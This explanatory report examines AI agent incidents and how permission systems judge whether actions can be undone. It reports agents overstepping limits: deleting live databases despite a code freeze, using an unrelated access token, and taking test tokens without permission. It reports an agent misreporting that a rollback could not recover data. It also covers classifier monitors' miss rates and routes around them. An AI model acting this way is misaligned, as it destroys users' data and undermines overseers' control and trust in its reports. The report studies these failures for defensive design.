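In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr says the agent then deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

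The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, would not work, and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. But the technology news site The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback also reversed database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data, according to Vanlightly's essay on what happens after agents make mistakes.

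Lemkin called the agent's false answer a lie. SaaStr also gives a more ordinary explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A language model can answer confidently about a recovery function even when it has no information about it.

According to SaaStr, the agent's false answer nearly prevented the recovery. Neon, which supplied databases for Replit's apps, says it typically keeps a history of changes for up to seven days. If that limit applied to Lemkin's database, he could have lost the data by believing the agent for another week.

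The Stack doubted that a project built so quickly should be called a production system, and noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The case is therefore weak evidence about why the agent deleted the database, but much stronger evidence of false pessimism, because the agent said the rollback would fail and the rollback succeeded. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim.

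Challenging it is usually worth the effort. Even a 5% chance of recovering $5,000 is worth $250, which easily justifies a ten-minute phone call.

### PocketOS: the backups that went too

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database.

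In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent ran into a problem with its credentials while working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway, using an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The volume contained the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

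When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, since a model can write a plausible account of any mistake afterward. If the agent did make that guess, it misjudged how far the deletion would reach. PocketOS could easily have rebuilt a test copy, so a deletion confined to staging would have done little harm.

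Crane also mistakenly thought his backups protected him. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deleted all its backups, but he called this warning "buried".

Railway's other safeguard also had a gap. In an earlier blog post, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway had announced that customers would have 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. This protected people who used the company's dashboard. But the agent used Railway's API, the interface for software, which deleted volumes immediately.

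On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team recovered it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for all customers, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable. Railway has since added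 the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

PocketOS therefore suffered both errors. False optimism left the live data exposed, and then reasonable but mistaken pessimism led Crane to rebuild three months of records by hand. The recovery couldn't undo Saturday's disruption to the rental businesses, and PocketOS would also have had to merge the recovered data with anything its customers had entered over the weekend.

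### Two customers who asked for the same rescue

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asked whether the company had any snapshot or backup. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread later closed automatically.

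Nobody has established whether Railway could have restored this customer's data. If its disaster backups included the volume, Railway was too pessimistic about recovery, and it was the only party that could undo the deletion. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the time Leib wrote about it. There is no proof that the attention changed Railway's response, but a customer without an audience would be unwise to expect the same treatment.

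News of the rescue then seems to have given another customer false hope. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer had lost the tables inside a database, including bookings and financial records, and asked for the same help PocketOS had received. The reply on the forum was that Railway's safeguards covered the loss of a volume. Here a valid command had emptied the database but left the volume intact. The customer closed the thread while trying to recover the data from a private snapshot, and complained that Railway's blog post had suggested wider protection than the company offered.

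Neither customer mentioned an AI agent. Their cases still matter for agents, which can send the same commands and read the same blog posts.

### Agents that spent cryptocurrency

In February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde sent all its holdings of one cryptocurrency, worth $441,000, to a social media user who had asked for a small donation, according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). The bot's developer, Nik Pash, traced the mistake to a crash caused by a tool name that was too long.

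SolanaFloor, a cryptocurrency news site, reports from his account that the restarted bot kept its long-term notes but lost the record of what it owned. It bought a few tokens to give away and then checked its balance. The balance was 52 million tokens, and the bot treated all of them as the new purchase.

The bot got the amount wrong, and nothing in Pash's account suggests that it considered whether anyone could reverse the transfer. But the payment method made the mistake much more expensive, because no bank was there to question the payment or ask for it back.

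*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI research model took tokens from a funded wallet without permission on 26 June. The model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and couldn't get the free tokens it needed for a test. The incident, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, did almost no financial damage because the tokens worked only on a test network and had little real value. But the model had no authority to spend them, even if they were easy to replace. A permission system that checked only whether an action was reversible could therefore have allowed the payment.

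### What each check would have found

The table covers the cases with an identifiable mistaken belief. For an agent, "belief" means what its actions or messages assumed.

| Case | Mistaken belief | Who held it | Check that would have exposed it | Reversibility misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A rollback can't restore the database | The agent | Read Replit's guide | Physical |
| PocketOS, deletion | Only the test system will lose data | The agent, by its own account | Look up which systems use the volume | Physical |
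| PocketOS, backups | The backups will survive a deletion | Crane | Read the backup rules or rehearse a recovery | Practical |
| Emptied database | Railway's disaster backups cover any loss | The customer | Ask which kinds of loss they cover | Practical |
| Lobstar Wilde | All the tokens come from the latest purchase | The agent | Compare the balance before and after buying | Practical, once the tokens had gone |

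Most of these checks would have taken minutes, but it is hard to know when one is needed, because someone who thinks they know a rule sees little reason to look it up.

### Why the same mistakes recur

A backup is useful only if it survives whatever destroys the original. PocketOS kept its data and backups on the same volume, so one command deleted both. Railway's off-site copies survived that command, but they didn't help the customer whose tables were gone while the volume was intact. Asking only whether a backup exists is therefore too vague, because whether it helps depends on the accident.

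Even a separate backup expires. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily backups for six days and weekly ones for 27. Suppose an agent corrupts a customer list and nobody notices for ten days. Every remaining daily backup will contain the damage. The latest undamaged weekly backup could have been a week old when the corruption happened, so restoring it could discard 17 days of work.

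The recovery window can also depend on the customer's plan. Replit offers seven days of history for live databases on its Core plan and 28 on its Pro and Teams plans, so an agent that doesn't know the customer's plan could misjudge the window by three weeks.

Companies change these rules, too. According to Replit's later documentation, a rollback does not change the database by default, and restoring a live database requires a separate procedure. Someone who remembered from Lemkin's case that a rollback restores everything would now be mistaken.

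In several cases, users had to rely on someone else to undo the damage. Crane contacted Railway's leaders within ten minutes of discovering the deletion, yet waited about two days for a recovery that took half an hour. After an outage at Railway in May 2026, another customer reported in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (2026) that Railway's own AI agent had attached an empty volume in place of his data. His website had been down for a week when Railway confirmed that the data was still there but that the outage had corrupted the database's log.

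Railway told him to make a backup and then run a repair command. He replied that his cheaper plan didn't include backups and that the command wouldn't run with the access he had, and the thread ends there. His data was physically recoverable throughout, but that didn't help him much during what he called an important week for the site.

A reversal can also destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a file erased a colleague's edits. When a customer restores a backup on Replit, the old data replaces the current data. Replit keeps the replaced version, but the customer needs its support team to get it back, so someone who restores the wrong backup can no longer fix the problem themselves.

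Finally, restoring a system does not undo effects outside it. After PocketOS went back to its old backup, newer customers no longer had accounts in its database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out, though he wrote this before Railway recovered the data. A similar legal problem arose in *Williams v Williams*, where changing the portal's record did not undo the divorce.

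### Which mistakes go unreported

These incidents can't show how often agents misjudge reversibility. Lemkin and Crane chose to publish their experiences, and both had large audiences. A company whose agent paid the wrong supplier or filed the wrong form would usually have good reason to keep quiet.

Most of the evidence also comes from software, partly because programmers began using agents early and have logs to share. As a result, none of the errors in the table concerns legal reversibility. That probably has more to do with who reports incidents than with how well agents understand contracts and court orders.

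Successful recoveries are even less visible, because people rarely write about restoring a file in 30 seconds. The available accounts also come from people with something to defend. Crane wrote his while angry and before he got his data back, and copies of it still describe three months of reservations as lost. Railway wrote its account to reassure customers.

False pessimism is probably harder to count than false optimism, because owners eventually discover a loss that false optimism causes, while someone who accepts a false claim that their data is gone may never learn otherwise. The permanence of the 13 April deletion looks questionable only because Railway recovered a different customer's database 13 days later.

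## How do existing systems judge whether an action can be undone?

In most of those incidents, someone could have found the mistake by reading a manual. But a permission system may have to judge a thousand calls a day, so its designers need a method that doesn't require researching each one. Most current methods use either labels that people attach to tools in advance or a language model that judges each call as it arrives.

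### Learning from experience

Older research tried to have software learn whether an action can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to automated planning, where an action counts as reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the starting state. Later researchers turned this yes-or-no test into an estimate that software could learn by trial and error.

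In 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues trained software both to do a task and to return to its starting position. The software also learned to estimate how well it could return from each state, and it could avoid states with low estimates. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues instead trained a model to predict which of two situations usually comes first. If a whole vase always comes before a broken one, breaking the vase is probably hard to reverse.

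Trial and error can teach an agent which actions are reversible in a simulator, but a company can't let an agent send real payments to find out which ones can be recovered. Training on the company's past payments would also be misleading. Money that leaves the company rarely returns, mostly because the payments were correct and nobody asked for them back. A model that learned reversibility from the order of events in those records would therefore treat every payment as irreversible, including those a bank would have returned on request.

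### The hints that tools declare

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Since March 2025, developers have been able to attach four optional hints to each tool. If a hint is missing, the agent's software should assume the riskier answer.

| Hint | What it means | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things, rather than only add to them | Yes |
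| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, an agent's software most often uses these hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. It might run a read-only tool without asking, but show a warning before a destructive one.

None of the hints directly shows whether anyone can undo the action. Deleting a file is destructive even if a saved copy makes it easy to restore. The Model Context Protocol documentation contrasts destructive changes with "only additive updates". Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could honestly mark an email tool as non-destructive, even though the sender can't take the message back. The idempotent hint, which concerns repetition, could have warned the traveller's agent not to retry a ticket purchase that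 seemed to have failed, but it wouldn't show whether the airline would refund the second ticket.

A hint also describes the tool in general, not a particular call. A payment tool has the same hints whether it sends $5 to a colleague or $50,000 to a stranger.

A dishonest developer can also mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The protocol therefore requires an agent's software to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted source. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during its design how software could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The maintainers now recommend using hints as one input among several and relying on stricter controls, such as blocking network access, to prevent anything that must never happen.

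As of March 2026, many developers had published tools without hints, and no agent software displayed the hints in its approval prompts. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a proposal to add a "reversibleHint" for effects that someone can undo. Whether an effect can be undone is the right question, but a yes-or-no answer would leave out who can undo it, by when and at what cost.

### Five classes for 536 tools

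Waghmare and Sufi offer a more detailed set of labels, called Reversibility Classes. They used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, programs that make tools available to agents.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested permission | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
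| R2 | A known further step makes up for the effect at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4 | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

R1 is the strictest class because it requires all three of the conditions described earlier for exact restoration. Even if an audit log fully records the earlier state, an action doesn't qualify as R1 when the agent has no authority to restore that state.

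The classes can depend on the details of a call. A database tool might be R4 in general but R0 for a narrowly defined kind of read. If a call has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. Unknown tools get R4. A company can also lower some classes by promising to save the earlier state before each call. The software checks that someone has confirmed the backup, but it doesn't make or test the backup.

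To see what the simpler MCP hints miss, Waghmare and Sufi converted them into classes for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. These classes differed from their own draft labels for 118 tools (24.5%), and were more cautious for 85 and less cautious for 33. No combination of hints produces R2, so the hints can't describe an action that a refund would remedy. If a company required approval for R2 and above, using the hints would omit approval for 20 tools that need it under the draft labels and require it for 41 that don't.

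These differences don't show which labels are right. Sufi also reviewed a sample of 150 tools with AI assistance and rated 148. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 of those (51%). This was a weak check because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 tools.

The two sets of ratings agreed on 58 of the 68 tools that the draft placed in R0 or R4, but on only 17 of the 80 in between. Of the 31 tools that the draft called exactly restorable, Sufi agreed about one. Most people can see that reading a file is harmless and that publishing a secret is permanent. But a permission system based on reversibility saves work mainly by recognising changes that are safe to make without asking, and Sufi agreed least often with the draft's labels for those changes.

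The classes didn't reduce the number of prompts in another test either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asks before any change. In 29 other runs, they could match a successful attack to a particular action. Their system would have stopped all 29 actions, compared with 18 for the simple rule, but only because it treated web browsing as a possible way to leak data.

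### When undoing an action erases later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tried out the promised recoveries. As described earlier, the simplest ones could erase a colleague's later work.

Safer methods avoided losing a colleague's later edits, but they sometimes left the agent's mistake in place. One restored a file from its saved copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. Another compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. When the colleague had edited a different paragraph, it removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's in all four trials. When both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

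Git, a version control system, has a command that moves a project back by one commit, which is a saved set of changes. The draft registry had therefore classed commits as exactly restorable, but the command did not always fully undo the agent's commit. If a colleague had made another commit in the meantime, the command removed the colleague's commit from the project's current history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. The command also failed to restore everything when the agent's commit had completed a merge of two versions of the project.

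The labels were sometimes too pessimistic. The registry placed a tool for updating database rows in R4 because the database saves each update immediately and offers no way to roll it back. But the researchers could restore the old value if they had recorded it, even after someone had changed a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the researchers' procedure left the newer value in place.

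Even closing a browser tab could not always be fully undone. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from an ordinary text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari. The researchers controlled the browsers in different ways, so the browsers may not explain the whole difference.

All these tests used artificial files and databases on the researchers' own computers, with cases chosen to probe particular claims, so they can't show how often recovery fails in ordinary use. Waghmare and Sufi also did not test what happens when someone changes a file at the exact moment it is being restored, and they don't claim that the classes reduce harm. The Git test still disproved an unconditional promise that an action is reversible, because a single failure is enough to do so.

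### POLAR: searching for a way back

Before an agent takes an action, POLAR, which Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for the steps that would reverse it. It uses the current contents of the database and handwritten rules about each tool. The rules have five tiers, and each gives a step a score between 0 and 1.

| Tier | What the rule states | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses the effect exactly | Confidence |
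| T2 | The effect is reversible while a stated condition holds | Confidence if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool makes up for the effect at some loss | Confidence × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | The effect reaches someone outside, as an email does | 0 |

"Confidence" is how sure the rule's author is about it. The score for a whole sequence is the lowest score among its steps. Kang and colleagues tested a version that blocks anything below 0.80.

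Suppose an agent wants to change a passenger's flight and add a bag. The rule for the flight change is in T3, with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 for the rebooking fee, so it scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The rule for the bag scores 0.99. The sequence takes the lower score, 0.855, and POLAR allows it. If a larger fee raised the loss to 0.20, the flight change would score 0.76 and POLAR would block it. Adding an email to the passenger would reduce the score of the whole sequence to zero.

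Taking the lowest score makes sense when one bad step ruins the whole outcome, because being able to remove the bag doesn't help a passenger who has lost the flight. But it ignores accumulated losses, so ten flight changes also score 0.855, even if reversing them would cost ten fees. POLAR adds up the losses, but only to choose between recovery plans that have already passed. The score combines someone's confidence in a rule with the cost of recovery, so it isn't a probability, and POLAR never tries the recovery to see whether it works.

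Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Task reward, a score for completing the customer's task correctly, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The largest gain was on airline tasks, where the average reward for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, rose from 0.291 to 0.473.

With POLAR, reward fell in five of six combinations for the two models that had earned the highest rewards without it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B dropped from 0.455 to 0.213 on shop tasks. None of the six models tested was among the strongest available by late 2026, so the losses are probably a better guide than the gains for a company that uses a leading model.

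Reward also doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, because blocking either a harmful call or a reasonable one could leave the task unfinished. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls in these tests, but nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless. In the shop, it often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately have wanted.

A further experiment raises doubts about the gains. Kang and colleagues restricted the airline system to T1 rules, of which it had none, so it blocked almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of experiments. An agent that often makes mistakes may do better when it does less. They acknowledge that they haven't shown POLAR to be better than a crude rule that blocks most changes.

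### One number for a whole task

Zhai and colleagues studied a different problem, in which a user changes their mind while the agent is working. They classify each action as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. They use "idempotent" to mean that an action changes nothing, which is narrower than its meaning in MCP. Their reversibility ratio is the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible.

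Suppose the office manager's agent has six tools, which let it read email, look up suppliers, draft payments, submit payments, update the ledger and send email. Reading email and looking up suppliers change nothing, and a bookkeeper can reverse a draft or a ledger entry, so the ratio of reversible tools to all tools is 4/6, or 0.67. If the company adds ten search tools, the ratio rises to 14/16, or 0.88, although the payment tool is as dangerous as before.

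The ratio is based on the tools an agent has, not the calls it makes. Zhai and colleagues infer that an agent making *n* calls should expect at least (1 − ratio) × *n* actions that it can't undo for free. With a ratio of 0.67 and 60 calls, that would be about 20 actions. But this holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that reads 58 documents, pays one invoice and sends one email also makes 60 calls, but only the payment and the email can't be undone for free.

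A single figure also leaves out the size and timing of the irreversible step. A $5 payment counts the same as a $5 million one. If the agent pays at the end of the task, the manager can change the instructions until then, but paying first removes that chance without changing the ratio.

The labels on individual actions were more useful. When a user changed an instruction, the researchers' method returned to just before the first conflicting action and continued from there. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over, and produced results of similar quality. All the tools were simulated, so no real recipient or bank could refuse to cooperate.

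### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model judges the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, it blocks anything "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and a later release extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

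The system allows harmless reads and edits to project files without a check. Other actions, including most shell commands and calls to outside tools, go to a classifier model that decides whether to allow or block them. The classifier first makes a quick, deliberately cautious judgement, then reasons at more length about anything it has flagged.

Auto mode checks for consent as well as reversibility, so it can allow an irreversible action if the user clearly asked for it. For example, "force-push this branch" permits the agent to overwrite the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. It blocks some actions, such as leaking secret data, whatever the user says.

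The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the classifier, and the results because an attacker could hide instructions in them. As a result, the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. For example, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job from a list, the classifier can't check whose job it is.

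Anthropic has filled one such gap by giving the classifier the project's current status before a Git command that could discard unsaved work. The classifier now has evidence of what the user might lose.

In the real actions behind Anthropic's first published error rates, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone too far. Because that second set was so small, the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, so better information about reversibility wouldn't have fixed those errors.

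The latest figures, from August 2026, come from different tests. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers described earlier. The safety company Apollo Research also created artificial attacks, and the miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses. It did not publish a new false-alarm rate with these figures, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

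*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested auto mode on harder tasks, which had a clear goal but an unclear target or scope. Auto mode missed most of the actions that went too far, partly because the agent could do the same damage by editing project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Ji and colleagues attribute the contrast with Anthropic's more favorable figures to the different tasks and don't claim that the company's figures are wrong.

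Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shall We Approve?* that auto mode, tested with a different model as the classifier, often allowed innocent-looking commands that ran harmful programs. Their alternative runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, shows a second model what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. This prevented much more of the hidden damage while rarely blocking harmless commands. But it works only if the effects stay inside the copy, so they cut off the copy's network access. As a result, a payment command could not reach the bank during the trial run.

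### A wire to the wrong company

Suppose the office manager types "pay this supplier's invoice", and the agent prepares a $5,000 wire to the wrong company. A permission system has to judge the call before anyone knows that it is a mistake. Under the American rules described earlier, the chance of recovering the money would depend on several facts:

- Whether the company's bank will accept the order at once or leave time to cancel it.
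- Whether the mistake is of a kind that allows a late cancellation.
- Whether the company owes the recipient money.
- Whether the recipient's bank would agree to return the money.
- Whether the recipient would still have it.

The results below are judgements based on how each method works, because none of the researchers tested this case.

| Method | Likely result for the wire | Legal facts it could take into account |
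|---|---|---|
| Learned reversibility | Irreversible | None, only how often money has come back |
| MCP hints | Ask, unless the developer marks the tool as non-destructive | None |
| Reversibility Classes | R3 or R4, so ask | That recovery needs someone else's help, and any fixed deadline in the tool's record |
| POLAR | Score of 0, so block | Whether there is time to cancel and whether the company owes the recipient, if the rules and database cover them |
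| Reversibility ratio | No verdict on the wire itself | None, beyond classing a settled payment as irreversible |
| Auto mode | Block, unless the classifier finds that the manager asked for this payment | General rules that the company has written for it |
| Trial run in an isolated copy | An attempted connection to the bank, which the second model may block | None |

Most of the methods would rightly stop this wire, but they would also stop a correct payment to a supplier that has always returned overpayments the same day. At 100 invoices a day, the company would again face 100 prompts a day. With the version of POLAR that Kang and colleagues tested, it would make no payments at all.

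Reversibility Classes come closest to describing the legal position. R3 fits a wire transfer that a company could recover only with the help of two banks, while R4 fits one that nobody will return. The company can't know which class applies until it asks for the money back. Saving a copy of its ledger doesn't lower the class, because Waghmare and Sufi don't count a saved file as a way to reverse a payment.

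POLAR can account for legal facts better than the other systems because a T2 rule can include a condition. Someone could write a rule that treats a wire as reversible if the company has scheduled it for the next day and the bank accepts cancellations until then. But someone could also write a T3 rule that treats a recall request as a remedy with a small fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the wire would score 0.855, and POLAR would allow it even if the recipient's bank was likely to refuse the recall.

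Auto mode might catch the mistake even without information about wires. If the manager types the supplier's name, the classifier can compare it with the name on the payment and block the wire. But it can't detect the wrong payee from the words "this supplier's invoice" alone, because the invoice is in an email, which is a tool result the classifier can't read.

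## How could an agent estimate legal and practical reversibility?

To tell whether a wire transfer is recoverable, an agent needs answers to the six questions used to describe Caldwell's car: who can undo the action, by when, at what cost, with what chance of success, what effects would remain, and what third parties will do in the meantime. Most of the answers depend on the payment method and the kind of recipient, so the company can work them out before the agent pays anyone.

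### A procedure in six steps

Suppose the office manager's agent is about to send $10,000 to a supplier by US wire. It could work through these steps:

| Step | The $10,000 wire | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| List the effects | Money leaves the account, the ledger changes, and the supplier gets an email about it | The agent's own plan |
| Identify the governing law and institution | One state's version of section 4A-211, the wire system's rules and the bank's contract | Look up, once the agent knows where the banks are |
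| Find the rule and its window | Free cancellation until the bank accepts the order, then only on limited grounds | Look up |
| Find who must agree | The company's bank, and later the recipient's bank too | Look up |
| Estimate the chance and cost of success | Perhaps 40%, at a cost of $200 | Data on past recoveries |
| List the residue | The real supplier waits for its money | The company's knowledge of its business |

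The agent has to repeat the later steps for each effect on its list, because some effects may be easier to reverse than others. For example, the bank may return the money while the email stays in the supplier's inbox. The agent should account for third parties' actions in the last two steps, since a recipient who spends the money makes it harder to recover and adds to the harm.

The company needs a lawyer where the text of a rule leaves a question open, such as whether a payment that exceeded the agent's instructions counts as unauthorised, or whether the recipient could keep the money because it was owed a debt. One answer can cover many payments. If a lawyer charges $800 to answer a question that affects 2,000 wires, the advice costs 40 cents per wire.

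### Expected unrecovered loss

The company can combine the answers into one figure, the average loss it should expect from a payment after trying to reverse any mistake. The formula needs five inputs:

- *p* is the chance that the payment is a mistake.
- *r* is the chance that a reversal succeeds.
- *L* is the loss if the reversal fails.
- *c* is the cost of a successful reversal.
- *h* is the harm that no reversal removes.

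A correct payment costs the company nothing extra. After a mistaken one, the reversal fails with probability 1 − *r* and the company loses *L*, or it succeeds with probability *r* and the company pays only *c*. The company suffers *h* either way. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected unrecovered loss, *U*:

*U* = *p*[(1 − *r*)*L* + *rc* + *h*]

The next table applies the formula to a misdirected payment of $10,000, with *p* at 1% and *h* at zero. All the inputs are illustrative.

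| Method | *r* | *c* | Calculation | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 0.9 | $50 | 0.01 × ($1,000 + $45) | $10.45 |
| Wire | 0.4 | $200 | 0.01 × ($6,000 + $80) | $60.80 |
| Blockchain transfer | 0.05 | $2,000 | 0.01 × ($9,500 + $100) | $96.00 |

If nobody could reverse a payment, *U* would be $100. The high cost of reversing a blockchain transfer contributes only $1 of the $96, because the company pays it only when a reversal succeeds, which is rare. Failed attempts also cost money, and the company should include that in *L*. If a failed recall of the wire would cost $800 in lawyers' fees, *L* becomes $10,800 and *U* rises to $65.60. A $500 penalty for paying the real supplier late would be part of *h* and would add $5 to *U* in every row.

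The card looks safest only because an *r* of 0.9 is appropriate when the merchant charged twice or never delivered. If the agent ordered the wrong thing, the cardholder usually has no grounds for a chargeback. With an *r* of 0.1, the card's figure becomes about $90, which is worse than the wire's. An estimate therefore has to specify the kind of mistake as well as the payment method.

The chance of a mistake matters at least as much as the chance of recovery. Doubling *p* to 2% doubles the wire's figure to about $122, while halving *r* to 0.2 raises it only to about $80. A company can't calculate *U* if it has never measured how often its agent pays the wrong company, however much it knows about recalls.

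### The cost of noticing late

The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the lower *r* becomes, because the recipient may spend the money or move it to another bank. If the chance of recovering the wire halves every three and a half days, an *r* of 0.4 on the first day falls to 0.1 after a week, and the expected loss on the wire rises from about $61 to about $90. The halving time is invented, but the example shows how delay can remove most of the wire's advantage over a blockchain transfer.

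The company can't know in advance when it will notice a mistake, so it should average over the possible delays. If it catches 70% of its mistakes on the first day and the rest after a week, *U* is about $70. Checking payments every afternoon could bring *U* back to $61 without any change in the law or the bank's rules.

Other methods need a different curve. The right to reverse an ACH payment ends five banking days after settlement, so *r* drops on the sixth. A card dispute can be almost as strong in the third week as in the first if the cardholder meets the deadline.

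### How often does misdirected money come back?

The FBI asks banks to freeze money that people have sent to fraudsters. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) covers 3,900 such cases, in which banks froze $679 million of the $1,164 million at stake, or 58%. The share was about 50% for victims aged 60 and over, and it ranged from 31% to 100% across the critical infrastructure sectors that the FBI lists.

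Frozen money has not yet gone back to its owner, so 58% may overstate *r* even for these cases. The cases are also selected, since the FBI's team contacts the recipient's bank only if a case meets certain criteria, according to its *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. Money sent by honest mistake might be easier to recover, since the recipient isn't trying to hide it, or harder, since the FBI won't be asking for it.

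Who asks a bank to freeze a payment can matter a great deal. In August 2025, a group of home buyers wired more than $449,000 to someone impersonating their attorneys. The buyers reported the fraud to their bank, and the real attorneys tried but failed to reach the recipient's bank. When the FBI's team asked for a freeze, the recipient's bank replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

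The Korea Deposit Insurance Corporation (KDIC), a public body in South Korea, helps people recover money they sent to the wrong account. KDIC's *Support for Recovery of Misdirected Money Transfers* explains that the sender must first ask their own bank to get the money returned. If that fails, KDIC can buy the sender's legal claim, trace the recipient and urge them to pay.

From July 2021 to March 2024, people asked KDIC to help recover 64.4 billion won sent by mistake, according to Asia Business Daily's *Forecast 'Recovering Money Sent by Mistake', Approximately 12.3 Billion Returned*. KDIC accepted cases worth 21.5 billion won and returned about 12.3 billion, which is 57% of the money in accepted cases and 19% of the money people applied for. Neither percentage is exactly *r*, because some accepted cases may still have been open and some rejected applicants may have recovered their money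 another way. Applicants should also have already tried and failed to recover the money through their bank, so including people whose banks succeeded would raise the rate.

Larger mistaken transfers seem to be recovered less often. In the first two years of its scheme for recovering money sent by mistake, KDIC repaid 7,015 of the 10,603 applicants it had accepted (66%), but 8.6 billion of their 14.9 billion won (58%), according to Asia Business Daily's *Forecast 'Recovering Money Sent by Mistake' After 2 Years... Who Did It?*

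Successful recoveries cost senders little. Asia Business Daily's *Wrongly Transferred 220 Million KRW Recovered Through KODIT's 'Return Support System'* describes 177 early cases in which the recipient agreed to pay. After costs such as postage and text messages, senders got back an average of 96.2% of their money, and they waited an average of 28 days. Before the scheme, people whose requests for a return failed had to sue, which took more than six months.

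Replacing the invented 40% for the wire with KDIC's 57% would lower *U* from about $61 to about $44. This is only a rough check, because the Korean cases involved a different banking system and a public body that pursued recovery. The FBI and KDIC totals also combine early and late requests, so a company can't use them to estimate how fast *r* falls.

An agent shouldn't use these figures to estimate the outcome of card disputes or registry corrections, which depend on different people and grounds. A company can count how many of its own past card disputes succeeded on each ground. The SEC's strict policy on deleting securities filings suggests an *r* near zero but doesn't provide a number.

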